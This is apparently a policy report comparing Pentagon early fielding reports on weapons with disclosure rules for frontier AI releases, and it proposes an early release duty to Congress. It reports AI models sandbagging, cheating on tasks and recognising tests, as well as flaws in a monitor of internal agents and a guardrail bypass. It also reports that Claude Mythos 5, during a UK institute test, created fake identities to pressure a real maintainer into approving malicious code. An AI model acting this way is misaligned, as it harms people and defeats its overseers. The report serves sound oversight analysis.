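The $300 million saving is hard to reconcile with the fiscal 2026 budget. Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, in Bloomberg, reported that House and Senate negotiators agreed on $336 million for Pentagon test activities, including the office. That was about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Saving $300 million that year would have required leaving nearly all of it unspent. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth who had produced the savings estimate.

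GAO agrees with Hegseth that weapons testing needs to support faster development. In December 2025 it criticised the Pentagon's testing policies for not consistently following leading practices that help deliver weapons when users need them. But one of those practices is to involve testers early, which requires staff. By August 2026, according to the letter from Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations. The two lawmakers also wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation.

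Cutting early fielding reports was a poor way to field weapons faster, because a service doesn't have to wait for a report before it uses the weapon.

### A shorter oversight list

According to GAO, DOT&E's list grew from 237 programmes in fiscal 2021 to 265 in fiscal 2024, then fell to 173 in fiscal 2025. By POGO's count, it fell from 251 to 152 over the summer of 2025.

GAO's and POGO's counts use different dates and probably different kinds of oversight. GAO's 173 programmes are those under oversight for operational or live fire testing, while POGO counted those under oversight for operational testing. The oversight list marks each kind separately, and the entry for the new rifle and its ammunition is marked only for live fire, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. A programme like that would belong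 in GAO's total but not in POGO's. Breaking Defense describes 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's yearly figures show that it is the number afterward.

The staff cuts don't explain every removal. Breaking Defense reported that some programmes had ended or merged, and that DOT&E had decided others no longer needed oversight. The public doesn't know how many fall into each group. Warren and Norcross asked whether the services or defense companies had helped choose the programmes to remove.

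The duty to report early fielding still applies to a programme removed from the list if the programme is expensive enough to count as major. But a report becomes less likely, because DOT&E may have nobody following the programme. The Director is also unlikely to designate a cheaper programme as major when the office has just dropped it.

DOT&E dropped the Mk 48 torpedo from its oversight because it was not a major programme, so Congress will probably not get a report if the Navy fields the next software version, APB 6, before its testing is complete.

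### Middle tier programmes

In February 2026 the oversight list included 15 of about 110 middle tier programmes, according to GAO figures that Warren and Norcross quote. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 so that DOT&E could oversee more of them. The law doesn't list middle tier programmes among those the office must oversee, so the Director largely decides which ones to cover.

Some of the other 95 or so do not need an independent tester, because they are small or are prototypes that troops may never use in combat. But the route is meant to get equipment to troops quickly, so early use is most likely there. The new rifle came through this route, and DOT&E recorded its faults only because the programme was on the list at the time.

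Action officers told GAO they were worried that the services could use the middle tier route to avoid operational and live fire testing, though GAO's published findings don't include a proven case of this. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle tier and classified programmes. Such a rule would make the greatest difference to early fielding if it also extended the reporting duty to those programmes.

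### Military AI

None of the 44 early fielding reports whose subjects are known has a title that identifies AI as the new element. DOT&E may still have assessed AI in some of them, since a title such as "Air Operations Center software" or the name of a combat system doesn't indicate whether the system uses machine learning. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Congress has ever received an early fielding report on an AI-enabled weapon.

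The existing rules could cover an AI tool, because DOT&E already reports on software releases and the Director can designate a cheap programme as major. But the rules are based on large, expensive programmes, so an AI tool is easy to miss. It may cost far less than an aircraft, arrive as an update to equipment already in service, and change again within months. Unless the host system is on DOT&E's oversight list or the Director adds the tool, nobody has to tell Congress that troops are using it before its operational testing is complete.

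Congress is also changing how the Pentagon tests software. Section 218 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 created an alternative testing pathway for designated programmes. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would tie one provision of that section to the Pentagon's software acquisition route. Much military AI is likely to be acquired through that route, so the details of the pathway could matter more for AI than the rules for conventional weapons.

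### From classified reports to a closed website

Secrecy about early fielding goes back to the first three reports in 2007, and section 4171(b) doesn't require a public version of a classified report.

The Pentagon also took the annual reports off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tom Christie, the Director at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He later favoured putting them back. Journalists could still get paper copies then, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, which summarised a Bloomberg story.

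In 2021 DOT&E moved to restrict material in the annual report as "controlled unclassified information", a label for non-secret information that the government still keeps from general release. It reversed that decision in January 2023. Responsible Statecraft attributes the reversal to a public backlash.

In the latest and much larger removal, on 30 July 2026, DOT&E took down the links to annual reports going back 25 years, POGO found. The link to the current oversight list now works only for people with a Common Access Card, the identity card for military staff and some other government employees and contractors. Henninger ordered the removal of the annual reports, according to Babel's summary.

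The Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defenses. This argument is stronger than the one from 2001. A single entry may reveal little, but software can compare 25 years of entries on a ship's radar, spare parts and combat system much faster than an analyst could. The reports describe weaknesses in weapons still in use, and some of those weaknesses take years to fix.

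The removal makes little sense as a way to protect the old reports, though. DOT&E had published them for years, and any foreign government that wanted them could have saved copies. The files were still on the Pentagon's website on 17 August for anyone who knew their addresses, and POGO has compiled its own archive. The security argument is stronger for future reports, but DOT&E could address it by leaving out specific details, as it already does when it puts findings in a classified annex.

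The removal also appears to violate federal law, according to POGO. One law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no special handling. Another requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must by law send to Congress. A general concern about AI seems unlikely to override either requirement. The posting rule, as POGO quotes it, also seems to cover unclassified early fielding reports, though DOT&E has rarely published those in full.

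Congress still receives the reports, so the committees still get the early fielding notice despite the removal. But the removal weakens the pressure that can follow a notice. The press, for example, learned of the Director's finding on the Mobile Gun System from the annual report. Most members of Congress don't sit on the defense committees and may also rely on public accounts.

Other sources are becoming less available too. Responsible Statecraft reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained controlled unclassified information. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, told the magazine that DOT&E's annual reports had already become much less informative than under Christie and Gilmore.

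A defense official wouldn't tell the magazine whether future annual reports would be public. The next one should cover fiscal 2026, the smaller staff's first full year. If it isn't public, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the number of early fielding reports has fallen.

### How Congress has responded

Congress has defended the office mainly through the office's budget. Section 904 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money each year for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties and to fund research centres such as IDA. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not meeting these requirements. The proposal to cut the office's budget by two thirds will test Section 904, but the section's wording lets the Secretary decide, at least at first, how much is enough.

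The negotiators on the fiscal 2026 spending bill also told Hegseth to report on the cuts within two months of the bill becoming law and to explain how the Pentagon would meet its independent testing requirements. Capaccio noted that their statement was not legally binding. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the staff cuts and restore the annual reports, which they said Congress had always intended to be public. Defense News reported that they gave him until 26 August to answer 26 questions. No reply or decision to restore the links has become public since.

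The House's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would partly undo the reorganisation. Section 212 of the version on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, would require the Director to have enough Deputy Directors to supervise the office's work and would restore their senior rank. The section doesn't set a minimum number of deputies or action officers.

The Senate committee's bill has no comparable section on the office's leadership. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), senators voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to move towards debating the bill, short of the 60 votes needed, and the House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. DOT&E removed the links eight days after the House vote, so the bill the House passed could not address the loss of the public reports.

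## What AI developers must disclose when they release a model

The company that builds a frontier model usually runs most of the tests, decides when to release it and writes the main public account of the results. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish such an account by the day of release, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of the three laws requires a developer to list the tests it left out.

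### From internal tests to release

Developers test a model during training and again shortly before release. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network by itself. Others measure tendencies, such as cheating on tasks or deceiving users. Testers also attack the safeguards by trying to talk the model into answering requests it should refuse. The company's managers then decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions.

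Some developers also let outsiders test a model before release, but what they can conclude depends on what the developer shows them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A model might do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities on purpose, and its final answers alone may not reveal this. METR therefore used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, the working text a model produces before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, though the checklist is only reliable if OpenAI's answers are.

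Developers normally release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then perhaps to selected customers or paying subscribers, and finally to the general public. In the first stage, a model can do consequential work for months before it has a release date. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), by August 2026 Anthropic was using its most capable models extensively for research and engineering, and its model Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its products and systems.

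The public account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards is usually a system card written by the developer. System cards can run to hundreds of pages and often include unflattering results. But the developer chooses the tests and decides how to describe them, and its revenue depends on the release. At the Pentagon, the Director writes the report, not the officials who are buying the weapon.

### The rules side by side

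The table covers the reports due when a developer releases a model. The rules on incidents and internal use are separate.

| | What triggers the report | Who writes it | Who receives it | When it is due | Must it list tests not done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | No |
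| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same | The developer | The public, on the developer's website | Before or at deployment | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027, some duties from 2028) | The same; the audit is yearly | The developer; an independent auditor writes the audit report | The public; two state bodies also get the audit report | Before or at deployment; audit report published within 30 days of receipt | No, but the auditor must explain each departure from the act |
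| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model with "systemic risk" on the EU market | The developer | The European Commission's AI Office | By the time of release, with a short extension in some cases | Partly: the developer must justify a lack of outside evaluation |

### California's law

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must all publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements by including the information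 in a system card.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. Ordinary unreliability, which often gets a weapon a verdict of "not suitable", is outside the definition unless it could lead to such an incident.

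A large developer has to summarise only the assessments it made under its own safety framework, a document it must write, publish and follow. The law lists the subjects a framework must address but doesn't prescribe any particular test. If the framework doesn't require a test, the developer can leave it out of the transparency report without comment. Skipping a test that the framework does require is riskier, because the developer must comply with its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The only gap a large developer clearly has to disclose is that it used no outside evaluators.

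When the report is due depends on the definition of "deploy", which is to make the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so a developer can send a model to METR for evaluation without publishing anything. Giving paying customers access triggers the report even if the general public doesn't have access yet. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger it.

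Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers have more discretion over updates. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the company that wants to release the update decides whether the change is substantial, and its own framework describes how it decides. For military systems, as with the F-22's software, the Director decides whether an update is different enough to need its own report.

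The developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals an earlier version and replaces it with a new article. The new article requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The transparency report is due before or at deployment, as in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements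 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's law differs from California's mainly in enforcement. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can make rules under it, so the state may be able to require more of developers without passing another act. Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

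Illinois added independent audits in a law that the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028. Auditors must pass conflict-of-interest screening (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explains each deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

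An auditor should notice if a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework. But the audit checks compliance, and a developer could comply fully with a weak framework. Unlike the Director, who decides whether a weapon's test was adequate, the auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's tests were good enough to support its conclusions about a model. The audit is also annual, so a model may have been on sale for most of a year before the auditor looks at how the developer tested it.

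Illinois also requires developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that claims about models are easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Levi and colleagues note that the state passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state regulation of AI developers.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation, including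 its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaking them.

The requirement to write a safety report for each release comes from the July 2025 code of practice, not the EU AI Act itself. The code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer must give the AI Office a "model report" by the time it places the model on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

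In a model report, the developer has to explain why it thinks the risks are acceptable. The report goes further on missing tests than the American laws do, because the developer must justify the lack of any independent outside evaluation. It doesn't have to list every other test it considered and dropped. The full report goes to officials at the Commission, but nobody is required to send it to the European Parliament, and the public gets at most a summary.

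### Late and missing documents in 2025

Before these laws, developers published system cards because they had promised to or thought it good practice, and in 2025 several documents were late. OpenAI gave subscribers access to its research agent, deep research, on 2 February and published the system card on 25 February. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, describing it as "experimental", and published a short model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety commitment it had made in 2024.

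OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on 20 August.

SB 53 would now prohibit most of these delays for any model above the computing threshold. Labeling a model "experimental" should not help much, because the requirement depends on whether third parties can use the model. A developer might still argue that a preview is mainly for evaluation, but that would be hard to defend for a product with many ordinary users. Whether OpenAI's reason for leaving out the GPT-4.1 card would be valid under the law depends on how much computing power went into the model, which outsiders often don't know.

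### Practice in 2026

Since the law took effect, disputes have shifted from whether developers published a document to whether the document is right. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with a system card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the card with OpenAI's published framework and alleged that the company had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards the framework required for a model this good at hacking. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework. The group could make the comparison only because OpenAI had published both documents.

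In addition to system cards, Anthropic published periodic risk reports on its models as a whole. The second, in August 2026, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Periodic reports are needed because a system card published on release day can't include a gap that the developer finds months later.

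The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on unreleased models and a section on limitations. Those limitations include the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes and recognise tests more often than it thinks. These admissions are useful, but they cover what the tests might have missed, not which tests Anthropic didn't run.

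OpenAI let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal controls. They spent three weeks at the company and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, according to a summary on the same site as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The findings cover the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified this.

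### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

METR's November review of the same Anthropic risk report shows what an outsider can add to a developer's account. One section of the report covered the risk that automated research will speed up AI development so much that safety work can't keep up. In the published report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

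Anthropic was less definite in the version it kept private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate there was slightly under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

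METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and so corrected the company's account of how close it was. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

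The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks on it from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

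Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

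Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and it is partly a safety argument for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In the military case, the defense committees receive the Director's classified reports in full, whereas nothing in the arrangement with METR gave any legislator the redacted evidence. The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic to get it, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

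The terms of outside reviews also vary, even at one company. When METR earlier reviewed the same risk report's section on misalignment, Anthropic had the right to veto publication. It did not do so and made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But that review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

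Both reviews also came late for anyone who wanted to act on them. METR published its review of the research section almost twelve weeks after the risk report, and nearly four months after the July date of the models it judged.

### Government testers

The British and American governments each have a body that tests frontier models, and both depend on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Both bodies test for dangers such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and try to break models' safeguards. Government testers may have access to classified expertise that a nonprofit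 lacks, which is especially useful for questions about weapons.

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, so Anthropic had the results in time for its decision. The institutes did not publish their findings until that November, four weeks after customers had started using the model. CAISI has also tested models that were already public, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025.

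Testing itself can cause incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed one such case: during a test by a UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real volunteer who maintained software on GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

Neither government set up its institute under a law that requires it to report to the legislature on each new model. Ministers answer to Parliament for the British institute, congressional committees can question Commerce officials about CAISI, and either institute can publish its findings. But if a developer releases a model that neither institute has tested, no official has to tell Congress or Parliament, whereas the Director must tell Congress when the military fields a major weapon early.

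California comes closest to requiring a regular report to a legislature. Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. The office must combine and anonymize the incidents, so legislators won't necessarily learn which model or company was involved. The law doesn't require the report to cover models released before their testing was finished.

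## Whether a similar duty would suit frontier AI releases

A duty modelled on paragraph (5) could suit frontier AI. It would require an official evaluator to send Congress an "early release report" on a model that its developer has released before adequate testing is complete. Congress would have to change the military version by requiring developers to tell the evaluator about each release, setting a fixed deadline for the report, and requiring developers to give notice well before they publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Even with these changes, the military record gives little reason to expect large effects.

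### Who has proposed something similar

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for civilian AI based on DOT&E or its early fielding reports. The argument, draft duty and worked example below are therefore new, though some existing proposals resemble parts of them.

The closest proposal is OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law. It would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, before release. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Paragraph (5) requires a report to Congress when a weapon is deployed before its operational tests are finished, but the blueprint includes no similar notice for models released before CAISI finishes its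 evaluation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of CAISI. The law would make its director the President's principal adviser on AI risks, and the director would warn the President and the National Security Council directly in an emergency. A Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki would create a federal evaluation programme that gives participants a formal report on each test and helps Congress judge whether AI systems could escape human oversight.

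Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has discussed DOT&E, but in connection with military AI. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she took the cuts at the office as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to adopt AI faster without the rigorous processes in place since the 1980s.

Critics have mostly attacked government approval of models, a much stronger power than a right to report on them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration able to hold up a developer's revenue could extract concessions, including over what a model may say. An evaluator that can't stop a release has less leverage, though the threat of a damaging report could still give it some.

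### The argument in five steps

The case for an early release report depends on five premises:

1. Developers release frontier models before adequate testing is complete.
2. Someone can say what adequate testing would be.
3. An independent author can get enough access to judge it.
4. Whoever receives the report can act on it.
5. The gain is worth the cost.

### Releases ahead of testing

Dates can show whether a weapon was fielded early. The *Ford*, for example, deployed before its initial operational test was finished. Frontier models have no equivalent test. Developers test up to the release and often continue afterward, and outside evaluators may get very little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of "razor-thin" deadlines and of developers limiting evaluators' access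 to details of the model.

A flaw found after release doesn't prove that the testing was inadequate, even if it makes the release look premature. In June 2026 the US government discovered a way past the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable 5 only days after the model's release, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Soldiers find faults in fully tested weapons, and a determined user may get past safeguards that experts spent months attacking. If a release counted as "early" just because something later went wrong, Congress could learn as much from the news as from a report.

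A written test plan would largely solve this problem. If the developer has to list its tests before release, a release is early when any of those tests are unfinished, whatever happens next. The developer could still write a very short list, so someone else has to approve it. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, operational testing of a major programme can't start until the Director has approved the plan in writing, including its projected funding. AI developers have no such obligation. They probably release some models before finishing tests that an outsider would want, but nobody can count the cases without approved plans.

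### What would count as adequate

The Pentagon is the only buyer of most of its weapons, so it can specify what a weapon must do, and the Director can ask whether a test was good enough to show that the weapon does it. A frontier model, by contrast, has millions of users with different purposes. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model used both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation.

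There is also no agreed way to measure the most serious risks. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology critique of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) makes this point about loss of control, AI that speeds up its own development, and even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. An official who called a test inadequate could therefore be expressing little more than a personal opinion, and the developer would have no standard to appeal to.

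DOT&E has had the same difficulty with military AI. Slides from 2023 published by NDIA, a defense industry association, list "defining test adequacy for AI enabled systems" among the office's research priorities. The slides also warn that the services might field such systems before testers know how to test them properly. A Department of Defense text on machine learning describes fixed test configurations as "a thing of the past" and says testing should continue after fielding.

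However, the Director has never needed a perfect standard to give a useful opinion. DOT&E judged the jammer's test adequate while stating the test's limits. An AI evaluator could do the same for each test. Without a general theory of safety, it could still report, for example, that experts had spent three weeks trying to break the released version's cyber safeguards, and that nobody had tested whether the model would sabotage research.

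The federal government may also set better standards. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, wants federal minimum standards that define an adequate safety framework. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI provides for a government benchmark to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

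An AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, a problem with no close military parallel. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its August risk report. Running more tests won't help if the model recognises all of them.

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) suggests adapting the military sequence so that developmental testing first checks whether a model seems reliable and governable, and only models that pass go on to operational testing. That second stage could include "real-world honeypots", realistic situations that tempt a model to pursue hidden goals. These could catch a misaligned model, but a model that passed might have recognized the test. An early release report should therefore describe how the evaluator checked for this, such as by reading the model's reasoning, as METR did with GPT-5.

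Frequent updates also mean that people use a different system from the one testers saw. Kalkar and colleagues argue that findings should apply only to the version and uses examined, and that an updated model needs a new review. The jammer's software raised the same problem, but a frontier developer may change a model, its safeguards or the software around it many times a year.

So the second premise holds in a limited form. An evaluator can judge whether the planned tests took place and how much each one proves, but not yet whether a model as a whole has been tested enough.

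### Access and independence

The Director can see a programme's records because the programme belongs to the Pentagon, but a frontier model belongs to a company, and access has so far depended on the company's consent. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported agreements that let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. The National Security Agency also has a main role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but its deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

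Developers have offered more access since then. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed independent evaluators with privileges like those of employees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such teams work continuously so they can follow up on fixes, and that they examine how the company monitors its own AI agents. But a company that can withdraw access has influence over the evaluators, and Kalkar and colleagues report that there have already been tensions over publishing the findings.

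Section 4171 addresses such conflicts by limiting the manufacturer's role in the test. It also bars the Director from hiring advisers who helped develop or test the same system for the military, unless the Director explains in writing why they will be impartial. The Pentagon's Inspector General reviews each exception. The programme pays for the test from the weapon's budget but can't choose a lenient tester. An AI law could copy this by charging developers a fee and letting the evaluator decide how to spend it.

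A government evaluator has conflicts of interest too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre, now under a longer name that includes "Super Intelligence", had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the spring the centre had lost a director, a former Anthropic employee, who was pushed out after four days, according to Axios. Cuts are also a risk, because DOT&E lost most of its civilian posts despite having much stronger legal protection than CAISI.

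Private evaluators would avoid dependence on the White House but might come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Khan thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. The best protection available is probably the rule that Congress gets exactly the same text as the Secretary. An administration could still pressure the author, but it couldn't quietly edit the text.

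### Whether anyone could act

Congress can respond to a bad report on a weapon by withholding money, as it did with the Mobile Gun System, but it doesn't pay for most frontier models. Its committees could still hold a hearing, subpoena records or write a law, but the developer might have replaced the model twice by then.

Federal agencies could respond faster. They buy AI services, and OpenAI's blueprint would bar them from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Within days of the discovery about Fable 5, the government also ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models. But Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully impose a general permit system without a statute authorising it.

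A late report can still do a lot of good when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can add a safeguard for every user at once or switch the model off. The Navy, by contrast, gave itself about five years to remove the anti-torpedo equipment from its carriers.

If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy, remove the safeguards and keep it. The developer can't recall those copies, so a report after publication could only help people prepare for misuse. This is a decisive objection to copying paragraph (5) unchanged, and the only good answer is to require the report earlier for these models. Even then, Congress can't easily make a developer in China give notice, although an American evaluator can test the published weights without the developer's permission.

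### Gains and costs

Requiring a notice is much less burdensome than blocking a release until testing is finished, because nobody has to delay a release and the notice's author can use existing data. The number of reports could be a bigger problem, because congressional staff might stop reading them. Five developers that each released a significant version every two months would produce 30 reports a year, compared with DOT&E's seven in fiscal 2025.

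Some of this work may become easier to automate. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the Defense Department is looking for a system that continuously tests new models as they come out. Even with automated tests, an evaluator would need a threshold for which changes count as "material", and would have to keep most reports on small updates to a page or two.

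The objection that disclosure helps attackers is more serious for AI than for weapons. A foreign navy gains little from learning that a ship's radar is unreliable until it fights that ship, but anyone online can use a working jailbreak the same day. But a developer can often fix a hosted model in days, whereas repairs to a ship can take years, so a short delay before publication would protect users better than permanent secrecy. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues for a similar division, with CAISI publishing one set of evaluations and keeping another classified.

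Judging by the military record, early release reports would stop few releases, if any. Their main benefit would be that someone who didn't profit from the release would tell Congress which tests were missing. Developers might also finish a test to keep it out of the report, which is the kind of influence LaPlante described at the Pentagon. These gains are modest and uncertain, but they probably still justify the effort if the reports are short and cover only the most capable models.

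### A draft duty

The table translates paragraph (5) and the provisions around it. The numbers of days are suggestions.

| Part | Military notice | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A decision to use the weapon, or to fund its procurement, before the full-rate decision | A developer opens a frontier model, or a materially changed version, to outside users or routine internal use before completing an approved test plan |
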